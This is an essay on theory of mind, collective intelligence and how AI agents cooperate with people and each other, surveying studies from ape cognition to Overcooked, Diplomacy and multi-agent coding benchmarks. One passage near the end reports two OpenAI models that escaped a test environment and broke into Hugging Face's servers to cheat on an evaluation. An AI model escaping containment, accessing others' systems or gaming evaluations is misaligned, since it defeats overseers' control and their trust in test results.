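Other machines can have false beliefs in the sense that matters for predicting what they will do. Suppose two AI agents are editing the same program, and one changes a file while the other is working from an old copy. The first can avoid a conflict only by keeping track of which changes the second has seen, the same ability that the Sally-Anne task tests. A shared record of every change would help, but engineers can't always provide one.

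Science also relies on testimony. A researcher reading an old paper has to consider what its authors could have known, what they took for granted, and whether they had a reason to exaggerate. AlphaFold did not have to do this because people had already collected and checked the protein structures it learned from. A system that chose its own data from the scientific literature would have to do more of it. Proving a theorem that someone has already stated precisely comes closest to needing no theory of mind, which may be one reason machines have advanced so quickly in mathematics.

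### Predicting people by other means

Yin and colleagues object that a model that passes these tests only predicts behaviour and does not genuinely understand mental states. Riemer and colleagues hold that what matters is the problem an ability solves, which is also the view Legg and Hutter took of the look-up table. An agent could in principle respond perfectly to others without any explicit model of their minds.

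Some predictors already work differently from people. The counting program in the rock-paper-scissors experiment had no concept of an opponent, yet it predicted its opponent better than any of the language models did. Maia-3 predicts people's chess moves, although nobody gave it any account of what players think. People also take shortcuts. In one experiment Gurney describes, they responded faster when a figure on the screen shared their view of some dots, but an arrow had the same effect, so they may not have been automatically taking the figure's perspective.

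Shortcuts like these fail when someone has an unusual reason for acting. Suppose Ann has opened the fridge on each of the last 200 mornings, but today her flatmate tells her, wrongly, that the milk is on the balcony. A program that counts her past actions will predict that she opens the fridge, while a person who overheard the conversation will predict that she goes to the balcony. Cuzzolin considers such rare situations one of the main reasons to give machines a theory of mind, because past behaviour is little help in them.

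A machine could handle these cases without resembling a person. It might lack the curse of knowledge, as GPT-5 appears to, and follow longer chains of beliefs than any person can. If its own reactions were nothing like Ann's, imagining itself in her place would be unwise. But to predict her correctly in situations new to both of them, it would need to keep what she has seen and heard separate from what is true, and combine this with what she wants. In Marr's terms, it could use an entirely unhuman procedure to solve the same problem that the story of Sally and her marble poses to a four-year-old.

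## Intelligence as the work of groups

People use theory of mind, the ability to work out what others are thinking, to cooperate and learn from each other. Some researchers think that this cooperation and learning explain most of what humans can do. If they are right, an engineer who copied a single human mind would miss the main source of human abilities.

Supporters of this view often cite the explorers Robert Burke and William Wills. In 1861 the two men ran short of food at Cooper Creek, in the Australian interior, where the Yandruwandha people lived partly on a fern called nardoo. Burke and Wills ate nardoo too, but apparently skipped the steps that make it safe, and both died. Their companion John King survived because the Yandruwandha took him in. The explorers' brains were as good as anyone's, but they lacked knowledge the Yandruwandha had built up over many generations.

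### The AI100 panel

Every five years, Stanford University's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100) returns to the same set of questions, including how well science understands human intelligence. The 2021 panel wrote in *SQ4. How much have we progressed in understanding the key mysteries* that researchers increasingly saw intelligence as collective, with each person as one part of a larger system. Most of the knowledge that people rely on from day to day is in other people's heads. For example, they think they understand how a toilet works until they have to explain it.

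The panel then compared people with machines. People can share intentionality, meaning they can pursue a common goal as a team. The panel thought this might require features that only humans have, namely a biological body with its own needs and a certain kind of cultural experience. Machines have enormous stores of data and can communicate with each other very quickly. The panel saw parallels between AI and human perception and memory, but concluded that AI was developing in ways that helped it support people rather than mimic them.

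The remark about mimicry is now outdated, because language models, which account for much of AI's progress since 2021, start by imitating human text. They support people but may also be replacing some of them. AI100's third report, published on 10 November 2026, cites a finding about workers aged 22 to 25 in jobs where AI already does part of the work, according to Infobae's *Stanford midió cinco años de inteligencia artificial* (2026). By June 2026, their employment was 19% below where it would have been if it had kept pace with that of their peers in less affected jobs. Danish research found no effect on earnings or hours, so the extent of replacement is still in dispute.

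*AI100 Longitudinal Study Examines How AI Has Entered the Mainstream* (Smith, 2026) lists the twelve main conclusions of the new AI100 report. One is that the main advances in generative AI came from using more computation and data. None is about machines that share goals with people.

### Shared intentionality

The psychologist Michael Tomasello has done the most to develop the idea of shared intentionality. Two friends walking to the station together share a goal, unlike two strangers who have the same goal and happen to walk side by side. Each friend knows that the other knows they share it, and if one stops to tie a shoelace, the other waits. Theory of mind alone does not produce this behaviour, since a poker player can read her opponents perfectly without sharing a goal with them.

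*The SocialAI School* (2023) turns Tomasello's work into tests that place AI agents in simple simulated worlds. The tests concentrate on abilities that begin to develop in a child's first year. In joint attention, a child and an adult look at the same thing and both know they are doing so. Pointing lets the child direct the adult's attention. In role-reversal imitation, a child who has played one part in a joint activity takes over the other person's part, which suggests that she understood the activity as a whole.

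In 2006 Felix Warneken, Frances Chen and Tomasello played cooperative games with children aged 18 to 24 months and with three young chimpanzees. At a set point in each game, the adult partner stopped playing. Every child tried at least once to get him to start again, but none of the chimpanzees did. Three chimpanzees are too few to represent a species, but the experiment shows what to look for in a machine. If it shares a goal with its partner, it should try to re-engage the partner when he stops.

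### Children and apes

A much larger comparison, *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (Herrmann, Call and colleagues, 2007), tested whether humans are generally cleverer than apes or mainly better at learning from others. The researchers gave 16 tasks to 105 children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. The physical tasks included keeping track of a hidden reward and choosing a suitable tool. In the social tasks, participants had to follow someone's gaze, learn a solution by watching a demonstration, or use another person's gestures to find a reward.

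The children did better than both chimpanzees and orangutans only on the social tasks, where they succeeded about 74% of the time and the apes only 33% to 36%. On the physical tasks, children and chimpanzees both succeeded about 68% of the time and orangutans about 59%, and chimpanzees beat the children at using a stick to reach a reward. If humans simply had more general intelligence, the children should have done better at everything. The researchers point out that the percentages themselves mean little, because guessing would often succeed on some tasks and never on others, but the difference between the two patterns is striking.

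Herrmann, Tomasello and colleagues call their explanation the cultural intelligence hypothesis. Children are born into a world of tools, words and customs that they could never invent for themselves. Early in life, they develop special skills for learning from others, which they use to acquire most of the other abilities that distinguish adults from apes. A child who grew up outside any culture would develop few of those abilities.

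One weakness of the experiment is that a human tested both groups, so the apes had to interpret the behavior of another species while the children did not. The children also had a parent in the room. These apes had grown up in close contact with human carers, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Chimpanzees can also be more socially skilled with each other than they appeared in these tests. According to *Old and New Approaches to Animal Cognition*, they direct information to group members who lack it.

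Later studies raise doubts about what the tasks measure. Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012), in *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, gave them to 18 macaques and baboons, whose results were largely similar to those of apes. *The lemur baseline* compares seven species, from mouse lemurs to chimpanzees, and finds no overall difference on the social tasks. A mouse lemur's brain weighs about two grams, so tasks that can't distinguish it from a chimpanzee may miss much of what larger brains do. The tie between children and chimpanzees on the physical tasks is therefore weaker evidence than it seems, though the children's lead on the social tasks is harder to dismiss.

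### A general factor for groups

The AI100 panel also relied on studies of adults. It wrote that a group's performance does not depend on its members' IQs, and that their empathy and turn-taking are better predictors. This claim goes back to a 2010 study in which Anita Woolley and colleagues tested 699 people in groups of two to five. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, which is why psychologists speak of general intelligence. The researchers looked for the same pattern in groups, using tasks such as brainstorming, solving puzzles and negotiating. Woolley reports in *Assessing collective intelligence in human groups* that a single factor, which she and her colleagues named collective intelligence, predicted over 40% of the variation in performance.

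The size of that figure depends on the number of tasks. If there are n tasks and the correlation between every two of them is r, the largest factor accounts for

(1 + (n − 1)r) / n

of the variation. With five unrelated tasks, r is 0 and the factor still accounts for 20%. To reach 40%, r only has to be 0.25. A group's score on one task would then predict about 6% of the variation in its score on another (0.25² = 0.0625). Such a factor may be real, but it leaves a great deal unexplained.

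In 2017 Marcus Credé and Garett Howardson re-analysed earlier data and found little support for a general factor in group performance. The same year, Timothy Bates and Shivani Gupta reported three studies with 312 people, in which individual IQ accounted for about 80% of the differences between groups. Turn-taking and the number of women, which had predicted performance in the 2010 study, made no difference. Christoph Riedl, Woolley and others replied in 2021 with data from 1,356 groups. They found the factor again and concluded that the way members worked together mattered more than their individual skill.

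Even so, the evidence about empathy is weak. Researchers usually measure it with the Reading the Mind in the Eyes test, in which people judge feelings from photographs of eyes. *Collective Intelligence in Human-AI Teams* (Westby and Riedl, 2022) reports that the test explained between 0% and 3% of the variation in performance among those 1,356 groups, depending on the task. The AI100 panel was too confident in stating that group performance doesn't depend on IQ.

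Judging photographs may be a poor measure of what people do in a team. Westby and Riedl looked for a better measure in data from 145 people, who worked in 29 teams of five to solve an imaginary art theft by text chat. Of the six clues to the culprit's identity, one was given to everyone and the other five were split among the team members, one each, so the answer became obvious only when a team combined its clues.

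The researchers modelled each player as combining her own belief with what she thought each teammate believed. With one teammate, the model is

final belief ∝ own belief × (teammate's belief)^α,

where α is the weight she gives to the teammate. Suppose her clues make suspect A twice as likely as suspect B, but her teammate's messages suggest that he thinks B is four times as likely as A. If α is 0, she ignores him and A remains twice as likely. If α is 1, his view counts as much as hers, and B becomes twice as likely. At 0.5, the two suspects are equally likely.

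A team's average α explained 51% of the variation in performance, but this is weaker evidence than it seems, because the researchers estimated each person's α from the answer she gave. Someone who answered correctly had probably needed her teammates' clues, so she would tend to get a high α. A measure based only on messages avoids this problem. It estimates how useful each message should have been to its recipient, given what the sender could tell the recipient knew. After a quarter of the messages, this measure explained about 8% of the variation in final performance. That is a modest share, from a small sample of 29 teams, but it is better evidence that theory of mind helps a team.

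### From human groups to machines

*No agent is an island* (Duéñez-Guzmán, Sadedin and colleagues, 2023) draws on research of this kind to argue against treating intelligence as a property of isolated agents, because natural intelligence developed in networks of interacting agents. Some AI systems already learn in populations, it notes, including the league that trained AlphaStar and the agents that mastered a team game called Capture the Flag. An opponent that keeps improving always provides something new to learn. But the paper's advice is for researchers who want to reverse-engineer intelligence to build human-like AI, so it does not establish that every route to AGI has to be social.

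In *An AI Theory of Mind Can Enhance Our Collective Intelligence*, Harré, Drysdale and Ruiz-Serra (2025) begin with the motto that all intelligence is collective. They count ant colonies and brains as collectives, and measure collective intelligence by how much more information the whole processes than its parts separately. For example, if two people each know one secret digit, they can tell whether the digits match only by combining what they know. They argue that theory of mind makes human groups unusually flexible, and expect AI with the same ability to improve these groups.

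That claim about mixed groups is plausible, but the motto gives no reason to think that a machine must belong to a group to be intelligent. If a brain is already a collective because it consists of neurons, then so is any artificial neural network.

The boldest version of the social view comes from three Google researchers, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*. They argue that earlier leaps in intelligence came from new forms of social organisation rather than better brains. A Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts, for example, did not need to understand the economy that his records made possible. In their view, language models continue this process, since they learn from what people have written to each other. They expect AI agents to copy themselves, divide up a problem and combine the results, so that intelligence grows "like a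 city" rather than culminating in a single enormous mind. They therefore want as much work on institutions for agents, with defined roles like those in a courtroom, as on the agents themselves.

They also believe that there is a society inside a single model. This claim draws on experiments that Evans and Agüera y Arcas helped to run, reported in *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (Kim, Lai and colleagues, 2026). The paper compares the written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1 on 8,262 problems with that of an ordinary chat model built on the same base. R1's reasoning was more likely to include self-directed questions, changes of perspective and the reconciling of conflicting views. To test whether such habits matter, the researchers identified in a smaller model a pattern of activity that typically accompanies "Oh!" in conversation. They tested the model on arithmetic puzzles, such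 as making 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4. (One solution is (30 − 25 + 3) × 4.) Strengthening the pattern raised accuracy from 27.1% to 54.8%.

The effect is large, but a society is not the only possible explanation. People also say "Oh!" when they notice a mistake, and strengthening the pattern made the model check its work far more often. Kim and colleagues attribute less than a quarter of the effect to checking and similar strategies, so the cause of the rest remains open. When they strengthened randomly chosen conversational patterns, the advantage over non-conversational ones was only about four percentage points. Conversation in general therefore seems to help much less than the "Oh!" pattern does.

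In another experiment, small models became more conversational when they were rewarded only for correct answers in the right format. Evans and colleagues interpret this as a rediscovery of the principle that reasoning is social. But the models had already been trained to predict human text, which is full of arguments, so reinforcement learning may have strengthened a pattern they had learned from it, as it seems to have done with R1-Zero's "aha moment".

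### Whether machines need a society

An ability that evolved because of social life can still work in a solitary individual. *Cognitive differences between orang-utan species* (Forss, Willems and colleagues, 2016) compared Sumatran orangutans, which are sociable in the wild, with the more solitary Bornean species. In zoos with similar conditions, the Sumatrans were better at solving problems. This fits the hypothesis that species with more chances to learn from others evolve greater intelligence, though the Sumatrans apparently evolved to be better at solving problems individually.

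People depend on groups partly because of limits that machines don't have. Everyone is born ignorant, learns slowly and dies, so knowledge survives only if people keep teaching it. Speech is also slow. Christophe Coupé and colleagues estimated in 2019 that speakers of a wide range of languages convey about 39 bits a second. At one byte per weight, DeepSeek's base model contains about 5.4 × 10^12 bits. Reading them aloud at that rate would take over 4,000 years, while a data-centre link of 100 billion bits a second could copy them in under a minute.

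Machines may also handle large groups better than people do. In Westby and Riedl's data, people did worse when they had more chat partners, even though they received more clues. The researchers' program, given the same messages, did best with the most partners.

A language model can also learn much of a culture from text without living in it. It can explain how to prepare nardoo because somebody wrote the method down. This weakens the claim that a machine needs a human-like upbringing to benefit from what earlier generations learned. The model still depends on society, because people had to discover the method and record it. Text also leaves out a good deal, such as what a particular family finds funny or how a nurse can tell that a patient is frightened.

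Copying one mind is less misguided than the social view implies. An educated adult has absorbed much of her culture, so a faithful copy of her brain would contain it too, whereas a copy of a newborn's brain would not. An engineer who could make one copy of the adult could also make a thousand and let them work together.

Unlike the members of a human group, the thousand copies would begin with the same knowledge and the same blind spots, so their agreement would be little evidence that they were right. Developers can make AI agents more varied by training them on different data or giving them different designs. But agents with different designs can't simply exchange weights, so they lose part of the advantage that machines have over people. Groups are most useful where no program can check the answer and criticism has to come from someone who knows something different.

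It is less clear whether AI agents can share a goal without the body and upbringing that the AI100 panel thought this might require. Infobae reports that in July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to cheat on an evaluation. Nobody had told them to. This doesn't establish that they shared a goal in Tomasello's sense, because each model may have been pursuing the same result alongside the other, like the strangers walking to the station. To tell the difference, researchers would have to see what one model did when the other stopped.

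## Working in a team with people

It is hard to observe whether two machines share a goal, but easier to find out whether people can work with a machine. In *What Question Would Turing Pose Today?* (2012), the Harvard computer scientist Barbara Grosz based a test on this, updating Alan Turing's 1950 imitation game, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in a typed conversation. Turing expected that in about fifty years a machine would fool an average questioner at least 30% of the time in a five-minute game. Grosz objected that people normally use language to get something done together, while players in Turing's game use it only to win. She asked instead whether a machine could serve on a team for a long time, in uncertain and changing conditions, without its human teammates noticing that it isn't human.

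The machine fails this test if its behaviour is so baffling that its teammates wonder whether it is thinking at all. It does not have to look or act like a person, or be mistaken for one. Engineers can work towards the goal in stages, starting with simple group tasks. A year later, in *A Multi-Agent Systems “Turing Challenge”*, Grosz wrote that the agents of the time were unlikely to pass except in very simple situations.

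Grosz thought a machine would need to know what its teammates know, can do and prefer, and to judge what to tell them and when. In one of her examples, a person drives home by route A 90% of the time and by route B the other 10%. Suppose a machine learns that route B is closed, and taking it would delay the driver by 30 minutes. A warning saves the driver 0.1 × 30 = 3 minutes on average, so it is worth giving only if the interruption is less of a burden to her than a 3-minute delay.

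### What teammates do

Two colleagues writing a report need common ground, which is what both of them know and know that they share, such as which draft they mean by "the latest version". They have to divide the work so that they don't both write the summary. They also have to keep their commitments. Once one of them has promised to write the summary, the other can stop thinking about it, but after a few broken promises she will have to check everything. If they have been editing different drafts, they have to notice and repair the misunderstanding before it does more damage.

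A machine could practise some of this with copies of itself. Common ground is different, because it depends on who the partner is.

### Left or right

Imagine a game in which two players choose left or right without talking, and each scores 1 if they choose the same side. Suppose 90% of people choose left. A program trained by self-play discovers that either side works perfectly with its own copy, so it settles on one by chance. If half of all training runs end in left and half in right, the average score with people is

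0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5.

If people choose left 90% of the time, a program that has watched them will choose left every time and score 0.9. It shouldn't imitate them exactly, because a perfect imitator would choose right 10% of the time and score only 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82.

Now suppose the program scores 1 if the sides match and the person scores 1 if they differ. As in rock-paper-scissors, no opponent can exploit a program that chooses at random, and here it averages 0.5 without knowing which side people prefer. In any two-player game where one player's gain is the other's loss, a strategy that guarantees a certain result against a perfect opponent will do at least as well against one who makes mistakes. This helps explain how AlphaGo Zero could beat people without seeing their games.

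In a cooperative game, a partner's mistake hurts both players. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) compares a small competitive game with a small cooperative one. In the competitive game, the program makes a safe move that should earn 3 points, but it gets 7 because the person makes a mistake. In the cooperative game, it makes the move that would earn both players 8 points if the person also made the best move, but the person doesn't, and they get 1.

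### Cooking with people

Carroll and colleagues tested this in a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*. Two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, put it in a dish and deliver it, which earns them 20 points. Some of the five kitchens were so cramped that the cooks got in each other's way, and in others they had to pass ingredients across a counter.

Some agents learned by self-play, or by playing with a population of other agents. Another learned by reinforcement learning with a human model as its partner, a network that imitated people and was trained on only about 16 recorded games for each kitchen. Sixty people then each played with one type of agent in all five kitchens. The agent that had practised with the human model scored higher than the others in three kitchens and about as high as the best of them in the other two.

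In a ring-shaped kitchen, the self-play agents usually expected everyone to walk round in one direction, so they bumped into people until the people gave way. In another kitchen, they used only one of the two pots and waited there while their human partner was filling the other.

The benefit of human data was smaller with real people than with simulated ones. Carroll and colleagues suspected this was because real people learned the agents' habits and worked around them. This also complicates Grosz's test, since a team can do well because its human members adapt well to a bad teammate.

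Carroll and colleagues also considered whether practice with an erratic imitation of a person might have helped simply because it exposed the agent to more varied situations, regardless of the imitation's accuracy. They thought this unlikely but couldn't rule it out. Later work suggests that variety matters a great deal.

### Cooperating without human data

In 2021 DJ Strouse and colleagues at DeepMind trained an *Overcooked* agent without using any human games. It trained with a varied group of self-play partners, including both early, clumsy versions and the finished version of each, so it had to cope with different habits and levels of skill. When playing with 114 human participants, it scored higher than an agent trained with a model of human play, and people preferred playing with it.

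Carroll and colleagues also wondered whether an agent that trained in many different kitchens would have to learn more general ways of cooperating. Kunal Jha and colleagues tried this in 2025, using a program that could generate billions of cooperative tasks. Their agent trained with only one partner but worked better with real people in unfamiliar kitchens than the agents it was compared with.

Researchers made similar progress in Hanabi, a card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and can give only a limited number of hints. Agents trained together had learned to hint "red" or "yellow" to mean that a partner's newest card was safe to play, a convention no human partner would have guessed.

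Hengyuan Hu and colleagues proposed a remedy called other-play in 2020. In their example, two strangers each pull one of ten levers and are paid only if they pull the same one. Nine of the levers pay 1 and the tenth pays 0.9. Self-play settles on one of the nine, so two separately trained agents match about one time in nine and earn 0.11 on average. But a stranger can't tell the nine apart, so it is more sensible to choose the tenth lever, which earns 0.9 every time. In Hanabi, other-play shuffles the names of the colours during training, so an agent can't rely on a code that gives red a special meaning. In a small test with 20 people, an agent trained this way averaged 15.75 points out of 25, compared with 9.15 for a self-play agent.

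How well a team scores does not fully determine how people judge an AI teammate. Ho Chit Siu and colleagues found in 2021 that Hanabi players clearly preferred a program with hand-written rules to a learning agent trained with other-play, although they scored about equally well with each. The players trusted the learning agent less and found it harder to understand.

*Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) describes another way to produce variety, by training each new practice partner to play well with a copy of itself but badly with the earlier partners. The researchers tested four agents with 25 people in the ring-shaped kitchen. Only the agent trained this way beat 3.25, the average score of people paired with an expert human. With so few participants and a p-value of 0.045, this is weak evidence of better-than-human teamwork.

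Practice partners also have to vary in what they want. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a person who prefers cooking tomato soup to onion soup. An agent trained by Strouse's method had only met partners who were trying to maximise the score, so it ignored the person's choice and added onions to the tomatoes, which made the soup worthless. The paper's solution was to add practice partners with invented preferences, including some that lowered the score. This still doesn't require human data, provided the invented preferences cover the real ones.

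The left-or-right game shows the strengths and limits of such methods. Suppose the game has ten rounds, and each person always chooses the same side. An agent that has practised with many different partners may learn to start at random and then copy its partner's last choice. It averages 0.5 in the first round and 1 in each of the others, or 0.95 per round. An agent that always chooses left, because most people do, averages 0.9. One that starts with left and then copies its partner averages 0.99. Human data is most useful at the first meeting, or when a mistake is too harmful to learn from.

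### Diplomacy

Human data is harder to replace when partners have to talk. In the board game Diplomacy, seven players compete for control of Europe. They negotiate in private, write down their moves and reveal them all at once. Nobody can keep winning for long without allies, and nothing forces an ally to keep a promise.

In 2021 Anton Bakhtin and colleagues at Meta trained an agent called DORA from scratch, without human games. It was superhuman in a two-player version of Diplomacy, where the only other player is an opponent. In the seven-player game without messages, self-play led DORA to a style that worked well only when the other players shared it, and that was incompatible with the style of agents that had learned from people.

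Meta's next agent, Cicero (2022), learned from over 125,000 games that people had played online, about 40,000 of which came with the players' messages. It planned its moves with a formula that balances winning against staying close to human play. Let Q(a) be the value the program expects from a move a, and τ(a) the probability that a person would choose it. The program looks for probabilities π(a) that maximise

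Σ π(a) Q(a) − λ Σ π(a) log(π(a)/τ(a)).

The first sum is the expected value of the program's choice. The second measures how far π has moved from human behaviour, and λ sets the penalty for that. The solution is

π(a) ∝ τ(a) · exp(Q(a)/λ).

Suppose people in a certain position support their ally 80% of the time and attack him 20% of the time, and the program assigns a value of 0.5 to supporting and 0.6 to attacking. If λ is 1, the program attacks 22% of the time, close to the human rate. At 0.1 it attacks 40% of the time, and at 0.01 almost always. Cicero also used the formula to predict the other players' moves, assuming they too would look for good moves while staying close to normal human play. It then wrote messages to fit its planned moves.

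In 40 games of an online league, Cicero scored more than twice the average of its 82 human opponents. It played anonymously, and no message during the games suggested that anyone thought it was a program, although one player voiced a suspicion afterwards. This is perhaps the closest anyone has come to passing Grosz's test. But the games lasted hours rather than months, and players had five minutes for each round of negotiation, so they wrote short messages. In 2024 Wichayaporn Wongkamjan and colleagues ran about two dozen more games and found that Cicero consistently outplayed people but was worse at persuading them. They concluded that it won mainly by strategy.

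The same idea has worked in Hanabi. In 2022 Hengyuan Hu and colleagues trained an agent with a penalty for straying from human play. The agent did better than human experts when paired with a varied group of people it had not met.

### Finding common ground

Language models are pretrained on a great deal of the human data that self-play agents lack, so they learn what "red" means and how people usually make arrangements. But *The Collaboration Gap* (Davidson, Fourney and colleagues, 2025) shows in an experiment with 32 models that knowing conventions is not the same as establishing them with a partner.

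Two agents had to find a way through a maze of 36 squares. Each received a text map with a different half of the squares hidden, so they needed each other's information. They could talk however they liked for up to 50 turns, but had to agree on every move. Their score was the fraction of the shortest route they had covered. If the route was eight steps long and they ended two steps from the goal, they scored (8 − 2)/8 = 0.75.

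Each model also did the task alone, once with the complete map and once with the two half-empty maps. Half of the models solved nearly every maze with the complete map. About a third did significantly worse when they had to combine the two maps. Almost all models did worse when two copies had to cooperate than when one worked alone, and the drop was especially large for small models trained to imitate larger ones.

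In a typical failure, two copies of xAI's Grok 3 lacked common ground despite their identical training. One described squares by row and then column, while the other read the numbers as column and then row. The first few messages didn't reveal the mismatch because the start, (1,1), and the goal, (5,5), are the same squares in both systems.

The opening message strongly affected the results. OpenAI's o3 usually began by defining a coordinate system, giving the starting position and asking for the missing squares. Paired with the weaker GPT-4.1 mini, it scored 0.77 when it spoke first and 0.62 when it spoke second, because it then tended to copy its partner's vaguer style. A single opening message from o3 considerably improved the results of two weaker models, even though o3 had seen only half the map. Davidson and colleagues point out that people usually start conversations with AI, so a vague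 request might hold back a capable model in the same way, but they did not test this with people.

Some models could also repair misunderstandings. When Gemini 2.5 Flash wrongly rejected a move, Grok 3 mini went over what each of them could see instead of giving in or insisting, and Gemini corrected itself.

An agent's confidence can matter as much as its proposal. Suppose Alice has evidence that makes left 55% likely to be correct, and Bob has independent evidence that makes right 90% likely. If they share only their choices, they are deadlocked. If they share their probabilities, they can combine the odds for left, (55/45) × (10/90) ≈ 0.14, and conclude that left has only a 12% chance of being right. *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably* (Shi, Hussing and colleagues, 2026) tested this exchange of probabilities on the maze task. Language models that stated probabilities often did no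 better than those that only named a move, because the probabilities were unreliable. The models did better once a separate program had corrected the probabilities, so that moves given a 70% chance were right about 70% of the time.

### Keeping commitments

In programming, an agent can do its own job well and still break its partner's work. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) contains 652 tasks in which two agents each add a feature to the same software. The features are compatible but usually involve overlapping parts of the code. The agents work on separate copies and can message each other at any time. A program then merges their work and tests both features.

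Agents using GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded on 25% of the tasks when working in pairs, about half the rate of a single agent building both features. Exchanging messages reduced conflicts between the two versions of the code but did not raise the success rate. Agents ignored direct questions, announced changes too late to be useful, and broke explicit promises. Occasionally a pair divided the work or negotiated sensibly, and this often led to success.

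Khatua and colleagues contrast these results with human teams, which they say usually become more productive when someone joins. The experiment shows that agents do much worse in pairs, but it doesn't show that the drop would be smaller for people, because no pairs of people were given the tasks. Software managers have known since Fred Brooks's *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) that adding programmers to a late project can make it later. Two people who couldn't see each other's code might also do worse than one person who knew both assignments.

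The problem persists in newer models. *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes two developers who independently give jobs to their own agents. One might want a list sorted ignoring capitalization while the other wants it in descending order, and both jobs change the same line of code. The researchers tested 155 such pairs of jobs. In some, the agents had to agree on how their separate pieces would connect, and in others they had to change the same code in conflicting ways.

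| Claude Opus 4.8 | Pieces that must connect | Changes that clash |
|---|---|---|
| One agent with both jobs | 86% | 62% |
| Two agents unaware of each other | 57% | 16% |

The agents in the second row didn't know about each other, so their result isn't really a failure of teamwork. But telling agents about each other made little difference, and letting them exchange messages recovered only a small part of the loss. Although they generally discussed the right things, they often read messages too late, or agreed on a design and then built something else.

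Agents can organise themselves in some conditions, though. In August 2026 METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reported that hundreds of agents had coordinated during a test without anyone asking them to.

### Anticipating the user

One reason agents make poor partners may be that developers have mostly rewarded them for solving problems alone. *Collaborative Theory of Mind* (Zeng, Das and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to write a draft, predict the user's reply, and revise the draft if it expects a complaint. The user sees only the final version. During training, the model learns from both the user's actual reply and its reward for completing the task, so it has an incentive to understand the user and to act on that understanding.

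The method raised accuracy on competition mathematics problems to 79.6%, compared with 74.1% for ordinary reinforcement learning. But a version that drafted and revised without learning to predict replies reached 77.8%, so about two thirds of the improvement came from revising. Prediction was more important in the other two tasks. It reduced the number of replies the user had to write by 8% in programming and 17% in writing, while the results improved. Encouraging the model to ask more questions made it worse at all three tasks.

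The "user" in these experiments was another language model, from the same family as the one being trained. It is much easier to predict than a person who is tired, has changed her mind, or doesn't know exactly what she wants. Zeng and colleagues say a study with human users is the most important next step.

### Experiments with human teams

In 2024 Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined 370 results from 106 experiments on people working with AI, published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI.

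In these studies, people and AI together usually did better than either alone if the people were better than the AI to begin with. When the AI was better, adding a person usually made the results worse, presumably because people could not tell when to overrule it. Combining them hurt performance most clearly in tasks that involved making a decision, such as judging whether a hotel review was fake. Combinations seemed to do better at creating something, though only about a tenth of the results came from such tasks. Most of the AI systems gave advice, so the findings are better evidence of how people use advice than of how they work with AI teammates.

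More recent experiments involve language models and realistic work. Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2025) asked 776 Procter & Gamble employees to develop ideas for new products, alone or in pairs, with or without a chatbot. Judges then rated the proposals. The results below are relative to people who worked alone without AI.

| Group | Improvement, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Two people | 0.24 |
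| One person with AI | 0.37 |
| Two people with AI | 0.39 |

One person with a chatbot did at least as well as two people without one. The chatbot also helped people produce ideas from outside their own speciality, which is one of the main benefits of having a colleague. But people handled any coordination, and the work lasted only a day, so the chatbot didn't need to remember anything overnight.

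Harang Ju and Sinan Aral (2025) paired over 2,000 people with either another person or an AI agent to make advertisements for a think tank. The agent could edit text, choose images and chat with its partner. People with an AI partner produced far more advertisements each and wrote better text, but pairs of people chose better images. The two groups' advertisements performed about equally well when the researchers ran them online.

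Results can be different for experts doing familiar work. In a 2025 METR study, 16 experienced programmers did 246 tasks on software they knew well, with AI randomly allowed or forbidden for each task. They took 19% longer with AI, although they believed it had made them faster. METR said in February 2026 that newer tools had probably reversed the slowdown, but that it could no longer measure the effect reliably, partly because many programmers did not want to do tasks without AI.

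People also disagree about what kind of partner an AI system is. *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (2026) found that some programmers see collaborating with an agent as a matter of how they personally use a tool, while others think the agent changes how the whole team works. According to the study, these differences will probably cause tension in teams. An agent might therefore suit one team member and exasperate another, which Grosz's test doesn't account for.

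None of these experiments lasted long enough to apply that test properly. A proper trial would follow teams of people and machines for months and compare how often people had to check, correct or work around the machine with how often they had to do so for their human colleagues.

### Whether AGI has to be a teammate

AGI, as usually defined, includes the ability to work in a team. Nurses, engineers and film crews all rely on colleagues to keep track of a shared plan, which an ordinary adult can learn to do. A system that could solve any problem by itself but regularly broke its agreements would not meet that definition.

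That follows from the definition, however, and does not mean a machine needs teamwork to develop its other abilities. The coding experiments suggest it doesn't. Claude Opus 4.8 could do most of the jobs when it had all the information, so it had the necessary programming skill even though two copies of it coordinated badly. An AI system may become superhuman in many fields while remaining bad at teamwork.

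A machine can be useful without being a teammate. Biologists use AlphaFold without negotiating with it, and the employees at Procter & Gamble benefited from a chatbot that had no lasting commitments to them. Teamwork becomes necessary when people want to hand over part of a long project and stop supervising it. Without teamwork, a person has to do the machine's share of the coordinating, and the time this takes reduces the benefit of using the machine.

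To work well with people, a machine has to know or discover their conventions, but it does not have to think as they do. The *Overcooked* agents learned to fit in with strangers by practising with varied partners, and Cicero used human games to choose moves that its allies would understand. Grosz's condition that nobody should notice a teammate is a machine is probably stricter than a team needs. A machine that reads a thousand pages in a minute is noticeably not human, but few teams would object if it also did what it had agreed to do.
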